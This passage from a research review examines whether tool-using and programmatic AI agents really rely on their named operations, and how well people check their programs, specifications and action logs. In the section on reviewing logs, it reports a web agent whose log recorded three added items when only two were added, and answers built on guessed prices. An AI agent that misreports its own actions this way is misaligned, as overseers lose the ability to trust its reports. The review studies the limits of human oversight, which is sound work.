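These figures are compatible with those for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, because Ma and colleagues looked only at questions where the tool seemed to make a difference, while Hou and colleagues counted every correct answer, including those the agent could have given without a crop. Such answers may be common. By Ma and colleagues' measure, 70 to 78 per cent of the change in performance during training also appeared when the models had no tool. A reader of a successful Qwen3-VL log can therefore trust the crop to explain the answer only if the model needed the crop, which the log doesn't show.

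Ma and colleagues also examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL could not answer without the tool, either before or after training, and still got wrong with it. The model had called the tool in 99 of these cases. The crop showed the wrong region in 52 of them, and in another 10 it was in the right place but the target remained hard to see. In the other 37, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer but the model answered incorrectly, so checking whether the crop contains the target would not detect these failures.

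The model's attention, meaning the weight it gives each part of the input, doesn't settle whether it uses the results either. Wang, Xing and colleagues found that their verdicts increased attention to helpful crops. They caution that this doesn't show that the answer depends on the crops, because attention is only correlated with use and text still received far more of it than images.

### Changing the result

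A stronger test is to change an operation's result and watch what the agent does next. In the earlier red-door example, `filter_colour` returned doors B and C. An inspector could replace this output with the blue door, A, and change nothing else. Ordinary code would pass A to the next step, and the agent would walk to it. A neural selector that also sees the camera image might still choose B, which would show that it had ignored the new output.

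Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran this kind of test on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They replaced the crops in finished attempts with crops from elsewhere in the image, kept the written reasoning, and had each model answer again. On V*, accuracy fell by 1.05 percentage points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither drop was statistically significant. When they kept the original crops and put mistakes into the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.09 and 8.20 points.

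This test may understate the influence of the crops. An agent often describes a crop after receiving it, so the reasoning that Liu and colleagues kept could still contain what the original crop had shown. They also trained an agent with a reward for small crops that are sufficient alone to answer the question. By their automated test, its crops were sufficient in 76 per cent of cases on V*, compared with 41 per cent for Pixel-Reasoner. But swapping the crops lowered its accuracy by only 3.66 points, so its answers still did not depend on them very much.

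Hou and colleagues changed tool results while the agent was still working, so it could react. When they returned a random crop of the image instead of the requested one, DeepEyes changed its later tool calls in 0.5 per cent of cases, Pixel-Reasoner in 6.3 per cent and CodeV in 44.5 per cent. CodeV's final answer changed in only 8.9 per cent of cases, often because it discarded the crop and reasoned without it. A test that checked only final answers would have missed most of its reactions. However, the tool-call figures include any change of action, whether or not it was a sensible response to the new image.

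Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, gave six agents random crops throughout each attempt. These are the results on V*:

| Agent | Accuracy with requested crops | Accuracy with random crops | Attempts that reached the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
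| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The last three agents often noticed that the image did not match their request and asked again until they ran out of calls, so part of their accuracy loss came from never giving an answer. Their accuracy was still well below normal when they were forced to answer at the limit, which suggests that the missing evidence also mattered. The effect depends on the task as well as the agent. Pixel-Reasoner lost 2.1 points on V* but 15.1 on a benchmark of real-world scenes.

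Wang, Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of a single call by comparing the model's margin after the real crop with its margin after a random crop, keeping everything before the result identical. The margin is the probability the model gives to the correct option minus the probability it gives to the most probable wrong one. For DeepEyes, the margin rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so about 87 per cent of the rise did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the benefit came from the crop's content.

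Even so, the researchers classified 71 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts on V* as "calling without looking", compared with 73 per cent for DeepEyes. The category includes attempts in which the margin was already above 0.95 before the first call, so a crop could add little. Many of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls seem to have been of this kind, confirming the answer that the model already ranked highest, though an unexpected crop could still mislead it. A call can therefore be unnecessary even when the agent uses the result.

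Training can use a similar comparison. *TACO* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts the score of the agent's answer before a call from the score of its answer afterwards. The reward is positive if the answer goes from wrong to correct, negative if it goes from correct to wrong, and zero if the score stays the same. This discourages calls that contribute nothing, but the difference also includes the benefit of any extra reasoning after the call. If an irrelevant crop prompts the agent to think again and find the correct answer, the agent is still rewarded for the call.

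All the agents in these tests had the original photograph as well as the crops, so they could ignore the results of the operations they called. Designers can prevent this by giving the selector only those results, as in SCoBots, whose rules receive just the relations calculated from the object list. But the agent then can't recover from a bad result. In Boxing, where the object list was often slightly wrong, the SCoBots rules lost more than 40 per cent of their score.

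## Can people predict or check an agent by reading its program or action log?

Even if every operation matches its name and the agent uses the results, a person still has to read the program or log and draw the right conclusion. Builders of readable agents rarely test whether people can do this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time, interpretable, explainable or transparent. Three cited social-science research to support the claim, and none had asked anyone but its authors to interpret the rules.

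The few studies with human readers used tasks that differ widely in difficulty. Predicting an agent's next move from its rule is fairly easy, but judging whether the rule is safe in every situation is much harder.

### Predicting the next move

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network. A decision list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action, so a person reads down it until a condition holds. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. The researchers also timed them.

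Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The comparison does not cover how many predictions were correct, so the higher ratings and faster times don't establish that participants predicted more accurately.

Silva and colleagues also simplified the network, reducing each weight to one of two values to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants later saw the full network, they said they would have given up. This strengthens the case for trees over networks, though most people would already expect participants to prefer a handful of comparisons to a page of multiplication.

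Balancing a pole is among the simplest of these tasks, because the state is just four numbers. In a similar test for an agent with named operations, people would see a list of objects and predict which operation comes next. Most people could probably use the symbolic rules of NEXUS, the Seaquest agent, to predict which skill it chooses, but not which joystick move it makes.

### Editing a program

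Trivedi and colleagues asked three people to each improve three imperfect programs that LEAPS had found by searching for reward. The participants could program but didn't know the Karel language or the tasks. They had 30 minutes per program to understand it, improve it by changing up to five statements, and then try again with at most three changes. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is a perfect score.

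| Task | Original program | Up to 3 changes | Up to 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

When people edited the programs by hand, rewards rose by an average of 97 per cent with three changes and 125 per cent with five. Most of the increase came from FourCorner, where the original score was very low. People can't improve a neural network by hand in this way, so being editable is an advantage of programs.

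The results are weaker evidence of how well the participants understood what they were editing, because the editing screen ran each new version and displayed its reward, so people could proceed by trial and error. The original FourCorner program consisted mostly of more than twenty right turns in a row. In one published edit, the participant left the turns in place and added a loop that runs four times, each time moving nine steps, putting down a marker and turning right. This solved the task, but the added loop was essentially a new program.

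The study also had no comparison group, such as people writing a program from scratch. Because the three-change attempt came second, participants may already have known a good solution.

### Judging whether a rule is safe

In an experiment, Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to check rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold throughout a period or at some point within it. For example, a rule can require a quantity to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

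Each case showed a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. A specification limited the plans the blue team could follow. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan that meets it could lose.

After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. On average, they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged about 33 per cent, and approving every specification without reading it would have averaged about 50 per cent, because half were valid.

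Participants approved specifications more often than not, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That approach fails as a safety check because a single losing plan makes a specification unsafe.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format had no significant effect on their accuracy, although they tended to prefer the English text. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, but all the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols).

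People who knew formal methods, the field that uses such notations, scored somewhat higher. But the 13 most experienced participants were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

### From specifications to programs of named operations

Siu and colleagues don't apply their 45 per cent figure directly to people who check real robots. Their participants were new to the task, didn't know how often specifications were valid, and lost nothing when they approved an invalid one.

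Programs should be easier to check than specifications, because a program usually picks one action in each state, while a specification leaves many plans open. In the capture-the-flag game, where the starting position is known and the opponents stand still, a person could follow a program move by move and see whether it wins. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers judged whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often, but they also had more training and only two answers to choose from.

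The same difficulty arises when a reader asks about every situation the agent could meet. The symbolic rules of NEXUS make the submarine surface when oxygen falls below 10, and anyone can apply that rule to a single state. But the rules alone do not show whether the submarine could ever run out of oxygen. That depends on how deep it might be when the level reaches 10 and how quickly the neural surfacing skill brings it up, and the rules specify neither. A reader who approves the rule after imagining one successful ascent has made the same mistake as the participants who stopped at one winning plan.

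Familiar names may even lead readers to assume what a program does instead of checking. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language for specifying software. When a specification referred to things in the real world, these experts often relied on everyday reasoning about those things instead of on the logic. Similarly, readers who see an operation called "find the red door" might assume it does what a search for a door should do and not check what the call returns.

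In another study of Z, students interpreted symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations only 63 per cent. Clear names mainly help with interpreting symbols, so the bias towards approval seems more likely than the exact error rate to carry over to programs of named operations.

### Reviewing what an agent did

An action log records only what happened, so its reader doesn't have to consider every possible case. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in these logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions, and screenshots.

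In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, which careful reading of the log could reveal. Three of those participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct answer. In another task, the agent added two items to a food order, but the log recorded three. The participant read the log and believed it, and could have discovered the missing item only by checking the browser.

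The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" summary listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer. The full log was available with all three.

| Summary | Wrong answers that people identified | Correct answers that people accepted | Average time |
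|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, so reading an agent's sequence of calls may not be a reliable way to check it. The comparison between summaries is weak evidence because each summary came with its own three tasks, and some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

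For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the full log. Twelve new participants each reviewed four finished runs with this display and four with a version of the original display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

People judged 77.1 per cent of the answers correctly with the new display and 72.9 per cent with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers rather than catching more errors.

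When people identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. They made the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met also received a tick. A summary of a log of named operations would have the same weakness if it ticked off "found the red door" whenever the detector returned a door.

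Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make such an effort in everyday use.

A log of typed calls would be shorter than these records and leave less to interpret. But some of the errors came from things the agent failed to do, such as question an assumption, and a call log has no entry for these. In the first study, for example, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

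### Missing defects in readable code

People can also be confident but wrong about a program when they can read all of it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

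They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to calculate a member's bill by adding approved charges and subtracting refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose the mistake. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards a test of this kind in the 71 cases:

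- In 65, they did some checking beyond the required automatic checks.
- In 40, they examined a risk related to the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they went on to fix it. (They fixed two more defects in other ways.)

The biggest drop was between the number of people who checked something and the number who checked something relevant. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Similarly, a reader of the program for `nearest_red_door` has to realise that distance could be the problem before constructing a useful test, such as a scene in which the closest door in a straight line is behind a wall.

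More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share fixed also varied widely with the defect, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the overall figure of 39 per cent may not apply elsewhere.

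People also seemed to check less carefully after the agent succeeded. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, people may check an agent least carefully when it usually works.

The study had no comparison group that oversaw the agent without seeing its code, so it can't show how much readable code helped. Some participants found defects by reading and testing the code, but for most of them access to it wasn't enough, even with a warning that the automatic checks were incomplete.

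### Measuring the work of reading

Because human studies are slow and expensive, Kohler and colleagues proposed two proxies that a computer can measure. They use the time a policy takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole program.

They began with networks that other researchers had trained on simple control exercises, simulated robots and Atari games. To imitate these networks, they fitted simpler policies: linear formulas, small neural networks, decision trees and "oblique" trees, whose tests use weighted sums of several inputs. This produced about 40,000 policies, 35,000 of them for the control exercises.

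Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy in plain Python, with every calculation written out in sequence, before measuring it. In its usual form, a policy can look like a single call to `policy.predict`, which runs software that processes many numbers at once. When they measured policies in the usual form, large and small policies of the same type received nearly the same score.

After the rewriting, readability depended on how it was measured. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by computing time, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. But when measured by program size, a neural network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

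They also compared readability with performance. On a simulated Moon landing, a neural network offered the best balance of the two by either measurement, while a tree did on Pong. Simplifying the landing policy up to a point did not reduce its reward. Only policies above a certain level of readability solved Pong, perhaps because simpler policies generalise better.

None of the simpler policies reached the 2,000-point target in Seaquest, where the state contains 180 numbers. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, so the search was less thorough than for the control exercises. Still, the number of values in the state was by far the best predictor of computing time across tasks. An interface that reduces a long object list to the few facts relevant to a decision could therefore make the rule much easier to follow.

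The evidence that these measurements reflect human understanding is indirect. Kohler and colleagues point out that their ranking by computing time agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than mathematical formulas. They also found that software took longer to verify neural networks with worse readability scores. Neither result shows that a person could predict what a particular policy will do.

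Both measurements also leave out whether the variable names mean anything to a reader. In the rewritten policy for the car in the valley, position and velocity appear as `s[0]` and `s[1]`. Replacing these with "position" and "velocity" would help a reader, but it would make the program larger and worsen its score. A person also takes much longer to multiply two long decimals than to compare them, while a computer does both at about the same speed.

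Perception modules are harder to measure. If `detect` counts as one step, the program looks simple even though a large network does most of the computation. The alternative is to write out the network in full, but then the program becomes enormous and the measurement doesn't reflect any benefit from naming the operation. Researchers applying the method to a programmatic action interface have to decide which operations to count as single steps, and that decision could determine the result.

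Loops are also hard to score. Kohler and colleagues note that if the number of repetitions depends on the state, the size of the written-out program changes from step to step. A short loop like those in LEAPS's programs could therefore score poorly on some steps, even though a person can read it quickly.

### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a test that takes meaning into account. If a program is interpretable, they reason, someone should be able to explain it in ordinary language well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Their LINT score uses language models in both roles:

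1. An "explainer" receives the program and a description of its programming language, and writes an explanation without jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. A "verifier" checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes another one.
3. A "reconstructor" receives the explanation and the description of the programming language, but not the original program, and writes a new program.
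4. The researchers compare how the two programs behave.

The restrictions on the explainer are essential because, without them, it could list every weight of a neural network. The reconstructor could then rebuild the network perfectly, but a person would understand it no better.

For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) × [B(π₁, π₁′) + … + B(πₙ, πₙ′)]

where π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. The reconstructor makes five attempts at each program, and only the best one counts.

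Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs that they knew to be more or less obscure. They compared ordinary solutions to ten programming problems with winning entries from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. They also added useless lines to 30 strategies for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. The more obscure the programs were, the lower they scored.

This shows that LINT responds to deliberate obscurity, but no people took part in the test. The programs that misled Dissanayake and colleagues' participants instead looked fine but contained a mistake, and LINT could easily give such a program a high score. One of its behaviour measures is the share of states in which the original program and its reconstruction choose the same action. If they differ only in the one state out of a thousand where the submarine runs out of oxygen, this measure still gives 0.999.

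Much of the activity in MicroRTS consists of workers collecting resources, so two quite different strategies can share most of their actions. Bashir and colleagues therefore also compared match results, the units each program built and the resources it collected.

LINT also cannot detect misleading names when the original program and its reconstruction can call the same operations. Suppose the explainer reads a call to `nearest_red_door` and writes "go to the nearest red door". The reconstructor can then use the same call and get a perfect score, even if the operation measures distance through walls or its detector mistakes orange doors for red ones. The score tests only whether someone can describe a program in terms of its operations.

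The result also depends on what the language model knows. Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may understand strategy games better than the program's intended readers, or may be unfamiliar with an unusual programming language. They used GPT-4. A stronger model would probably rebuild more programs correctly, which would raise scores without making the programs easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with human readers as the gold standard. Only such studies can detect a bias towards approval, because neither LINT nor the measurements of time and size require anyone to decide whether a program is safe.

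## Does the decision program stay readable as tasks grow?

Participants in Siu and colleagues' study misjudged specifications that were at most 49 symbols long. Policies for harder tasks can be much longer, and Seaquest allows a direct comparison between two ways of writing them.

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, presented NUDGE, a system that picks joystick moves with logical rules. One rule for Seaquest fires to the left if an enemy is visible, at the same depth and to the left of the submarine, and the submarine is facing left. NEXUS, by contrast, uses its rules only to pick a skill. Emunds and colleagues compared the two programs with three measures:

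- Rule size is the number of rules or branches in the program.
- Rule length is the total number of conditions in those rules. Each condition is a predicate, a statement such as "the enemy is visible" that can be true or false of the current state.
- Average decision path length is the average number of conditions that a reader has to check to reach a decision.

| Program | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision |
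|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The symbolic version of NEXUS shows how the last column is calculated. If oxygen is low, one check is enough to choose "surface". If oxygen is fine and some divers are still missing, the reader has made two checks and next checks whether an enemy is close. If none is, the fourth check is whether a diver is available. The four branches take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3. That average treats every branch as equally likely, although the submarine spends much more time on some than on others.

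The average of 23.56 checks for NUDGE assumes that a person reads the 16 rules in order and checks every condition of each rule that fails, so the first rule takes one check and the last takes 46. This can overstate the checks needed, because a reader can drop a rule as soon as one condition is false. If every failed rule failed at its first condition, the average would be about 10.4 checks, which is still more than three times the figure for NEXUS.

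The figure of 23.56 may be too low in another respect, because NUDGE, as Delfosse and colleagues describe it, doesn't stop at the first rule that applies. It gives each condition a degree of truth between 0 and 1, applies all the rules at once with learned weights, and turns the results into a probability for each action. A person working out a choice by hand would need all 46 conditions and the weights.

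The neuro-symbolic version of NEXUS has the best figures in the table, but its rules only produce a shortlist, from which a network chooses. A program can therefore do well on these measures by leaving hard cases to a network.

### Where the complexity went

The measures also leave out the neural skills, as Emunds and colleagues acknowledge. Of NUDGE's 16 rules, six deal with aiming and firing, four with dodging, four with reaching a diver and two with surfacing. NEXUS has three skills in place of these groups, so part of the complexity has moved out of the program and the reader can no longer see it. A reader of the NUDGE rules can see that the submarine turns round when an enemy is behind it at the same depth. In NEXUS, whatever the agent has learned about turning is somewhere in the "fight enemies" network, whose layers have 64 units each. The connections between just two such layers have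 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

Despite its longer program, NUDGE averaged 47 points in Seaquest, compared with 2,229 for the symbolic version of NEXUS. In Kangaroo, however, NUDGE completed 110 per cent of the level (presumably by continuing into the next one), compared with 84 per cent for symbolic NEXUS.

### Why rules multiply

Much of the length of NUDGE's rules for Seaquest comes from repeating the same behavior for different directions. Going to a diver takes four rules, one for each direction the submarine can move, and the rules for aiming and firing come in mirrored pairs. A skill such as "rescue divers" removes this repetition from the program, while an interface with finer actions would add more.

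More objects don't always mean more rules. NUDGE's rules contain variables, so one rule about "an enemy" covers two sharks or twenty. But a new kind of object can need its own rules. The two rules for dodging missiles repeat the two for dodging enemies, with "missile" in place of "enemy".

Exceptions add rules too. "Surface if oxygen is low" is one rule, but a good player might first shoot an enemy that blocks the way, unless the oxygen is about to run out. Emunds and colleagues warn that writing a rule for every such case could make the program long and hard to read, which is why they also tried the neuro-symbolic version. Three yes-or-no conditions distinguish up to 8 situations, and ten distinguish up to 1,024. Someone has to work out which of these situations need their own rule, though most won't.

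A system that learns its rules has to choose from even more candidates. Delfosse and colleagues note that the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of actions, objects and relations. If a game has four objects and three relations, such as "left of", that can each hold from any object to any other, there are 36 possible facts and 630 ways to combine two of them into a rule for one action. With eight objects, there are 168 facts and 14,028 pairs.

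As tasks grow, a good program becomes hard to find before it becomes hard to read. NUDGE starts with simple rules, adds one condition at a time and keeps the rules that best match the choices of a trained neural network. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, the smallest version of NUDGE had 8 rules. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a Loot agent with 40 rules generated without the network's guidance, and it performed worse than NUDGE. A long program may just contain rules it doesn't need.

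Arithmetic can make a policy unreadable even when the task is small. Emunds and colleagues print a policy for Pong, a game with two paddles and a ball, from INSIGHT, a system that writes policies as formulas. The formula for one of the upward moves adds up 20 terms, half of them squares or products of paddle positions.

### Longer tasks in Karel's grid world

A short program can handle a long task, because a loop can repeat a few lines as many times as needed. Keeping the program short is harder when the agent has to switch between different kinds of behaviour.

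LEAPS searches for a single program to control Karel, the simulated robot. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Program Machine Policy* that such methods had produced only programs under 120 tokens (words and symbols) long, for tasks under 400 steps. They designed five Karel tasks that take more than 3,000 steps. In one, Farmer, the robot has to fill the grid with markers and then collect them all, for ten rounds.

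Their method combines several short programs:

1. It uses a search like that of LEAPS to find a program that earns some reward on the task.
2. It searches for more programs, marking down any that resemble those it already has. It also runs each candidate in random sequences with the earlier ones, to find programs that work well together. It stops at three or five programs, depending on the task.
3. It trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to decide which program runs next. The network receives the current grid and the identity of the program that has just run, and it can also end the episode.

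Lin and colleagues describe the result as a state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of modes and switches between them. Each mode is a readable program. The table gives average rewards on the five long tasks, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | One program (LEAPS) | Neural policy | Several programs in random order | Program Machine Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seesaw | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
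| Up-N-Down | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Farmer | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The agents in the last two columns use the same readable programs and differ only in how they choose the next one. That difference accounts for nearly all of the reward on four of the tasks. A person can't read how the network makes this choice, so Lin and colleagues call their agent "only partially or locally interpretable". Once the network has picked a program, a person can read what the robot will do until that program ends.

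A simpler state machine can be extracted from the network to make the switching more readable. The extraction method reduces each view of the grid to one of a few codes and records which program follows which under each code. The machine uses 4 codes for Inf-Harvester, 11 for Inf-DoorKey and 31 for Farmer. With 31 codes and five programs, a complete table of switches could have 155 entries. The codes are labeled O1 to O31 but have no descriptions, so a reader might learn that O17 leads from the second program to the fourth without knowing what the robot sees in O17. Using fewer codes shortens the table, but the machine may then perform worse.

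Lin, Lee and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, present what is essentially the same method, with the same scores, as a neural selector that chooses among readable options. They give an example from Inf-DoorKey, where the robot goes through four rooms and opens doors by picking up markers in some rooms and putting them down in others. The selector called the options in this order:

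5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, 4, 5

A reader can look up each program and follow what the robot does, but the option numbers don't indicate a purpose, and option 5 is used both to pick up markers and to put them down. Nothing readable explains why option 2 came after option 4. Lin and colleagues concede that the selector is hard to interpret and again offer an extracted state machine as a partial remedy.

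The new comparisons include hill climbing, a search that makes random changes to one program and keeps the best result. On Inf-Harvester, where the robot has to pick up nearly 400 markers, hill climbing scored 0.88, while the selector scored 0.79 with its three programs. On the other four tasks, hill climbing scored between 0.14 and 0.31. A single readable program can apparently handle thousands of steps if they are repetitive enough.

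### How large an optimal program has to be

A compact program may exist even when a search fails to find one. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) proves that, for one class of grid worlds, an optimal program of limited size exists whenever the target can be reached.

The paper's world is a flat, square map divided into regions with straight sides. Each region allows movement only in certain directions, such as up, right and anything in between. The agent starts at a known point and has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible. One instruction per region isn't always enough. In one example, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left.

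Each program is a sequence of loops. Within a loop, each instruction specifies which edge the agent should head for from its current edge, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches a particular edge. On a spiral map with five regions, a single loop of four instructions takes the agent around repeatedly until it reaches the centre.

The limit on size comes from counting loops and instructions. A map with n regions has at most n² edges. Each loop ends at an edge that the path has not visited before, so there are at most n² loops. Shabadi and colleagues show that the first loop needs at most 12 instructions, the second at most 24, and so on. The total is therefore at most

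12 × (1 + 2 + … + n²) = 6n²(n² + 1)

which grows roughly as n⁴. This is polynomial growth. Doubling the number of regions multiplies the limit by about 16, whereas under exponential growth each additional region would multiply it.

For five regions, the formula allows up to 3,900 instructions, although the spiral needs only four. For 20 regions, it allows up to 962,400. These are worst-case limits, and typical programs may be far shorter, but a program within the limit can still be much too long for anyone to read.

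The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The map is two-dimensional, every move succeeds, and the whole map, the start and the target are known in advance. An algorithm produces the program by working backwards from the target, so the agent doesn't learn by trial and error. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable. The proof also counts each coordinate as one unit of space, however many digits it has, which Shabadi and colleagues say is unrealistic. When they count the digits, the space needed for a single coordinate pair can grow with the number of moves in the path.

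Even a short program of this kind may not mean much to a reader. This is a line from the program for the spiral:

```
From [(14, 12), (26, 0)] ->
    Target [(14, 14), (28, 28)], Preference: (14, 14)
```

It sends the agent from one diagonal of the spiral to the next, as close as possible to the point (14, 14). Someone with the map can trace the route, but the coordinates don't show that the purpose is to spiral inwards. Shabadi and colleagues leave methods for reasoning about and verifying such programs to future work. They also ask whether much smaller programs might be nearly as good as optimal ones. The answer may matter more to a reader than the size of an optimal program.

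### A cap on depth

Some researchers limit the size of the program and accept a possible loss of performance. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) do this in *Scheduling That Speaks* with ProRL, a system that learns programs for job shop scheduling. In this task, each of a factory's jobs consists of operations that need particular machines in a particular order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. At each decision, the program picks one of five rules of thumb that factories already use, and that rule determines which operation goes next.

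One of the learned programs looks like this, with the names of the rules written out:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining first
else:
    shortest processing time first
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST describe the balance of the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining times and the shortest remaining operations. If all five values are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the job with the most work remaining goes first. If ST alone rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the weights are hard to explain, as with the policy for the car in the valley.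 Hu and colleagues had the language model ChatGPT-4.1 write an explanation of this program, which suggests that even two conditions may need some interpretation.

ProRL limits programs to a depth of 4. Hu and colleagues took this value from earlier work on programmatic policies and justify the cap by saying that people find large programs hard to understand. If depth counts the conditions along one path, each decision involves at most four weighted sums. A full program of that depth has 15 conditions with six numbers each, or 90 numbers. At depth 8, it would have 255 conditions and 1,530 numbers.

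Hu and colleagues also prove that deeper programs can come closer to the best possible policy. Under their assumptions, the best program of depth d falls short of that policy by no more than

(L_V + L_Q)/(1 − γ) × cᵈ

L_V and L_Q measure how sharply the expected return can change between similar states, and γ is the discount factor. Each condition splits a set of states in two, and neither part can be larger than c times the size of the whole, where c is less than 1. If c is 0.7, the last factor is 0.24 at depth 4 and 0.06 at depth 8.

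With five inputs, a value of 0.7 is probably optimistic. If four conditions each halve the range of a different input, the diagonal of the remaining set of states is still 63 per cent of its original length. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a program of depth 4, so experiments have to justify the cap.

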